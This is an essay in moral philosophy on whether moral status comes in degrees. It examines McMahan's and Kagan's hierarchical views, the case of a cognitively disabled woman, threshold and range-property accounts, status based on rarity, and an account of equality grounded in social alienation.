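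Another example inclines him the other way. He imagines a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, hopes or fears. He calls it an unconnected individual, because nothing in its mind links one moment to the next. If it vanished and an exact duplicate took its place, he thinks nothing would be lost. Its pain would still be bad, and someone should stop it for the creature's own sake. But he finds it hard to believe that the reason to stop it is as strong as the reason to stop the same pain in a person.

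McMahan concludes that there are two kinds of reason to prevent suffering. One comes from how bad the suffering is, and the other from the status of the being that suffers. He considers treating status as a multiplier that is never less than 1. If the creature's suffering is −100 and a person's is −90, and the person's status doubles the strength of the reason to help, the figures are

creature: 100 × 1 = 100

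person: 90 × 2 = 180

so the person comes first. On this scheme nobody's pain counts for less than it is worth, whereas Kagan's fractions seem to discount the pain of animals. McMahan admits that Kagan could avoid this by giving the simplest creatures a multiplier of 1 and people a higher one. He also suspects that it is more accurate to add the two reasons than to multiply them, as long as the reason from status grows with the badness of the suffering.

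The unconnected creature may be a misleading example. Readers may find it hard to picture agony in something that has no wish for it to stop, so they may imagine a milder pain and then conclude that the pain matters less. The kidney stones are easier to imagine, and that example supports Singer's view.

Status seems to matter more in killing. McMahan describes a twenty-year-old who will die within hours without a new organ. Surgeons could take one from a pig that would otherwise live for ten more years, or secretly kill a patient who has only days to live, no friends or family, and no wish to die early. The pig would lose more good life, and the human organ would be slightly more likely to work. McMahan still thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, and that the patient's higher status best explains why. He is inclined to think that an animal's suffering matters less than the same suffering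 in a person, but finds it hard to believe that it could matter much less.

### Humans with lesser capacities

Noor is forty and has a severe cognitive disability. She knows her family and loves music, but she has never spoken, and her mental abilities are roughly those of a dog. If moral status depends on mental capacity, hers seems to be no higher than a dog's, and a laboratory that is allowed to experiment on dogs would also be allowed to experiment on her.

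Under equal consideration, Noor's pain counts exactly as much as a professor's, and so does the dog's. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* points out that some animals can enjoy and suffer more than some people with severe impairments can, and that Singer's principle then puts the animals' interests first. Someone who wants Noor to have the same protection as other people, and the dog to have less, needs a different justification.

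Kagan replies that Noor could have been a person, by which he means a being with sufficiently developed mental capacities. He calls this modal personhood. *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang, 2024) explains that Kagan counts the capacities a being has, might later have, or could have had. This gives Noor a higher status than the dog, but a lower one than most human beings. Kagan expects many people to find that hard to accept, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

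It is hard to say which possibilities should count. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin, becomes a person and writes poetry. If such a vitamin is possible, every dog could have been a person. Kagan might answer that this possibility is more remote than Noor's, since a single different gene might have been enough in her case. But it would be strange if her claim to good care depended on how easily she could have been someone else.

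His other, more practical suggestion is that the best rules for people to follow might give everyone like Noor full status, perhaps with exceptions for the most extreme cases. People are bad at judging how severe an impairment is, and they may be unable to bring themselves to treat impaired human beings no better than animals with similar minds. Kagan leaves the question open because the answer depends on facts about human psychology. Part of Noor's protection would then depend on other people's reluctance to treat her that way, and if they lost that reluctance, the best rules might protect her less.

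Rarity, complexity and wonder protect Noor no better. She cannot ask open questions, so a standard based on wonder might exclude her. Her brain is probably far more complex than a dog's, so complexity would place her above the dog, but it might still rank her below people with more typical brains. If only fifty people had her condition, rarity could place her above everyone else, but she could lose that status if doctors found fifty thousand more.

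### Unequal adults

Noor's case is unusual, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary adults, who differ in memory, self-control, imagination and everything else that might give them status. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He is fairly comfortable with slight differences in their status, because they are trivial compared with the gap between a fly and a person, and people could ignore them in practice.

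Small differences in moral status would be hard to ignore. Suppose that one drowning man has a status multiplier of 1 and another has 1.01. If everything else is equal, a rescuer who can save only one of them has a small reason to choose the second, which is enough to break the tie. People who believe in equality would object even if the difference were one in a million, because they think the first man should have the same chance of rescue.

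McMahan thinks that this problem affects any view on which status rises smoothly with mental capacity. He explains that such a view is attractive because a child develops gradually, so there is no week in which she goes from the status of an animal to that of a person. Our species also evolved gradually from animals with much simpler minds. But a smooth scale that gives dogs and chimpanzees different status will also give healthy adults different status from one another, and McMahan leaves this conflict with human equality unresolved.

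A few philosophers accept unequal moral status among adults. Simpson (2024), in *Ethical Implications of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that a person's status depends on how well they behave. Saintly acts raise it, and atrocities lower it, in extreme cases below that of some animals. Simpson relies mostly on intuitions about whom to save from a burning building. Braus (2025), in *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, proposes that a being's status depends partly on how reliably it will reduce suffering overall.

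Most people would probably save a nurse from a fire before saving a murderer, but this is weak evidence that the nurse has higher moral status. They may think the murderer deserves less help, or that the nurse will save others. If the murderer breaks his leg in prison, a doctor should still set it, and should be as careful with the anaesthetic as she would be for the nurse. Neither explanation would make rarity or complexity easier to defend as a source of status, since people can deserve blame for cruelty but not for having an ordinary brain.

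### Beings above us

If people can have a higher moral status than animals, there is no obvious reason why other beings could not have a higher status than people. Kagan accepts that such beings could exist, and finds the thought humbling but tolerable. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* explains why others are more worried. Most people think it is permissible to save a man from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it will kill five sheep. By the same reasoning, it might be permissible for beings far above us to sacrifice many people to save one of their own, and to experiment on us or eat us. If one of them had a multiplier of 10, so that its interests counted ten times as much as ours, its life would outweigh the lives of nine people who each had as much to lose.

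The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people have good reason not to create such beings. Ingmar Persson replies that this is bias in favour of ordinary humans. He says that if morality allowed the superior beings to sacrifice us, nobody could morally object when they did. Agar answers that justice requires giving priority to the worst off, and in a world with superior beings, the worst off would be human.

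Beings with better minds than ours might also be better at moral reasoning, but this would lead them to treat us well only if morality forbids them to treat us as we treat sheep. If the hierarchy is correct, good moral reasoning would lead them to apply it to us. Morality might forbid such treatment if a person's right not to be killed has a fixed strength that does not shrink when beings of higher status exist.

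Schwitzgebel doubts that a being would rank above humans just because it had more of what gives humans their moral status. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, he observes that people who feel joy and sorrow more strongly, or who are more rational, do not deserve more consideration than others. There may be a threshold that gives full status to anyone who reaches it, in which case beings with vastly greater abilities would be our equals. He allows for exceptions, such as a being with a morally important capacity that humans can no more understand than a sea turtle can understand cryptocurrency.

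On this view, a species that wondered far more deeply than humans would not outrank them for that reason. The same threshold could also keep ordinary adults from outranking one another, if someone could explain where it lies and why.

### Drawing a line

The American philosopher John Rawls based equality on what he called a range property, which things have equally if they fall within a certain range, even if they differ within it. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, though some are nearer the centre. For Rawls, the relevant property is moral personality, the capacity to have a conception of what is good in life and a sense of justice. Some people have a finer sense of justice than others, but everyone who has these abilities to a sufficient degree is equally a moral person.

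The circle shows that equality is possible, but it doesn't explain why status should depend on being inside the circle and not on distance from the centre. Allen Buchanan's account of persons does more to explain this by basing their status on the capacity to hold one another accountable by giving and heeding reasons. Someone who argues very well must still justify her conduct to someone who argues badly. Each can ask the other "Why did you do that?" and deserve an answer. But neither a baby nor Noor can take part in this practice.

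Kagan reaches a similar result by a different route, which he calls practical realism. He thinks people should choose moral rules that suit creatures with limited knowledge and willpower. A rule with a hundred levels of status would cause constant mistakes, so he predicts about half a dozen at most. To illustrate, he suggests one level for people and five for animals:

- dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
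- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

People would normally judge an animal's moral status by its species, with exceptions for obvious cases such as a retriever that writes poetry. Because there would be so few levels of status, Kagan expects all ordinary adult humans to share the same one.

This makes human equality depend partly on our ignorance of one another's mental capacities. If a cheap and accurate scanner could measure everybody's capacities and display the results on a phone, the case for a single level of status would be weaker. Kagan could point out that people would still misuse the results, or forget what a long list of levels meant. But someone with a low score might reasonably feel that she had only ever been treated as an equal for convenience.

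### Why there?

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) is the most detailed recent attack on thresholds. If a being needs 5 units of rationality to have full status, one with 4.9 ranks far lower than one with 5, even though the two are almost exactly alike. Nobody can explain why the line is at 5 and not at 4.9 or 5.1, so the paper concludes that any such line is arbitrary.

Many philosophers, Buchanan among them, answer that the line is merely fuzzy. Nobody knows exactly when an evening becomes dark, but noon is light and midnight is dark. The paper replies that a fuzzy zone has edges too. If the unclear cases run from 4 to 6, someone must explain why they do not start at 3.9. It adds that fuzziness may be harmless when parents tell children to come home at dark, but is much harder to justify when the line determines how much a being matters.

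Some thresholds on a scale are set by nature, such as the temperature at which water freezes, while others are chosen by people, such as the pass mark for an exam. The paper argues that no law of nature sets the level at which full moral status begins. It also argues that a convention would be a poor basis for deciding who has full status, since people could choose conventions that exclude anyone they disliked.

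One way to avoid choosing a level is to give equal status to everyone who has any amount of the relevant ability, but this has odd results. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a being that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, ten years apart, and each time the goal is lunch. On this view, it would have the same status as an ordinary adult. *Artificial Persons* (2026) objects similarly to basing equal status on sentience, arguing that such a dramatic change in standing would be wildly disproportionate to the step from no feeling at all to "its merest flicker". The paper recommends asking whether AI systems have the abilities that make someone a person, such as being reasonable and rational, before asking whether they share a trace of experience with shrimp.

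*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* keeps thresholds but gives them less importance. Suppose that a dolphin has 4 units of the relevant ability, a three-year-old child has 6 and an adult has 10, and that the threshold is 5. Since the threshold could as easily have been 4 or 6, the child's interests should not count far more than the dolphin's, though they might count twice as much. If the adult and the child are equals, the adult's interests should not count far more than the dolphin's either. The paper concludes that people cannot consistently believe both that all persons are equal and that persons are far superior to animals, and that they should give up the belief in superiority.

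The conclusion is too broad if it covers all animals. A mouse is far below the line, and the paper allows large differences in status between beings that are far apart on the scale. All persons could therefore be equal to one another and far above mice, but not also far above dolphins and great apes. Many people who care about human equality could accept that, especially if it meant only that dolphins deserve much better treatment than they get. Newborn babies are a harder problem, because a newborn may have fewer of these abilities than a dolphin, and the line doesn't secure equal status for anyone below it.

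### Births and massacres

A threshold helps the case for wonder more than the case for rarity or complexity. The ability to ask any open question at all is a fairly natural threshold, even if its edges are fuzzy. It would explain why a nurse who rarely thinks about the universe has the same status as an astronomer who thinks about little else, and why neither would rank below an alien who wondered more deeply. It would not help Noor, and its defenders would still have to explain why a child's first "Why?" should give the child a much higher status than a chimpanzee that gazes at a waterfall.

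Complexity has no such natural threshold. As with dignity, the status would come from the abilities a brain gains at a certain level of complexity, so a simpler brain with the same abilities would have an equal claim to it.

For rarity, a line would make things worse. Rarity does have one advantage, because if the relevant kind is humanity, every living person is exactly as rare as every other. But their shared status would change with the population. Imagine that the only people in the world are 100 islanders, each with a status of 1, and that status varies inversely with numbers, as in Callicott's rule for deer:

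status of each person = 100/N

When a child is born, N becomes 101 and everyone's status falls to about 0.99, so parents who have a large family weaken their neighbours' claims. If a gang then murders half of the original hundred, leaving 51 people, the status of every survivor, including the murderers, nearly doubles to about 1.96. In the real world a single birth would make almost no difference, but the effect would add up. The world's population has doubled since the mid-1970s, so by this rule everyone alive then has since lost half of their status.

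Replacing the sliding scale with a threshold would combine the small changes in status into one disastrous change. If the islanders have full status as long as there are no more than 100 of them, the birth of the 101st leaves all of them without it, including the baby, and a single murder restores it to the survivors.

A defender of rarity could count everyone who ever lives, as Greaves does in stating Hurka's rule, so that killing people would not directly make the survivors rarer. But a massacre would still reduce the total, and so raise everyone's status, because the victims would have fewer children than they otherwise would have had. Each birth would still lower everyone's status. And nobody could know her own status, because it would depend on how many people will be born in the future.

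A gentler curve would shrink these changes but not reverse them. They go in the wrong direction whenever a person's status rises as the number of people falls. Wonder and complexity do not have this problem, because a survivor's capacity for wonder and the complexity of her brain do not depend on how many other people die.

### Equality without the sacred

The equality of persons may not rest on an ability that everyone has in equal measure. In a July conference talk, Rogers (2026) argues that existing threshold accounts cannot explain why the threshold matters and so lead back to status in degrees. Rogers also rejects the idea that equality is simply a commitment people make because denying it has had terrible results. That idea would provide an objection only to hierarchies that do have terrible results, and it leaves unclear what people are committing to.

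Rogers proposes that equality is based on the badness of social alienation. Suppose a town ranks its residents by mental capacity but treats everyone gently. Those with low scores have enough food, good doctors and safe homes, but nobody with a high score will marry them, ask their opinion or let them settle a quarrel. They live among people who regard them as lesser beings, and this is bad for them even if the scores are accurate. This defence of equality does not depend on claiming that human life is sacred, or that people are equally clever or equally full of wonder.

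The account might also protect Noor better than Rawls or Buchanan can, because she could be lonely in such a town without understanding the scores. Its implications are less clear for a ranking that alienates nobody, perhaps because only one official knows of it. If that ranking would be harmless but still false, something other than alienation must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the relevant distinction, between a being having a certain status and other people having good reasons to treat it as though it did.

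Alienation is bad for the person who suffers it, so the reason to avoid it at least concerns her own good. The same may be true of a dog that has slept by the family's fire for ten years and now has to live alone in the yard.
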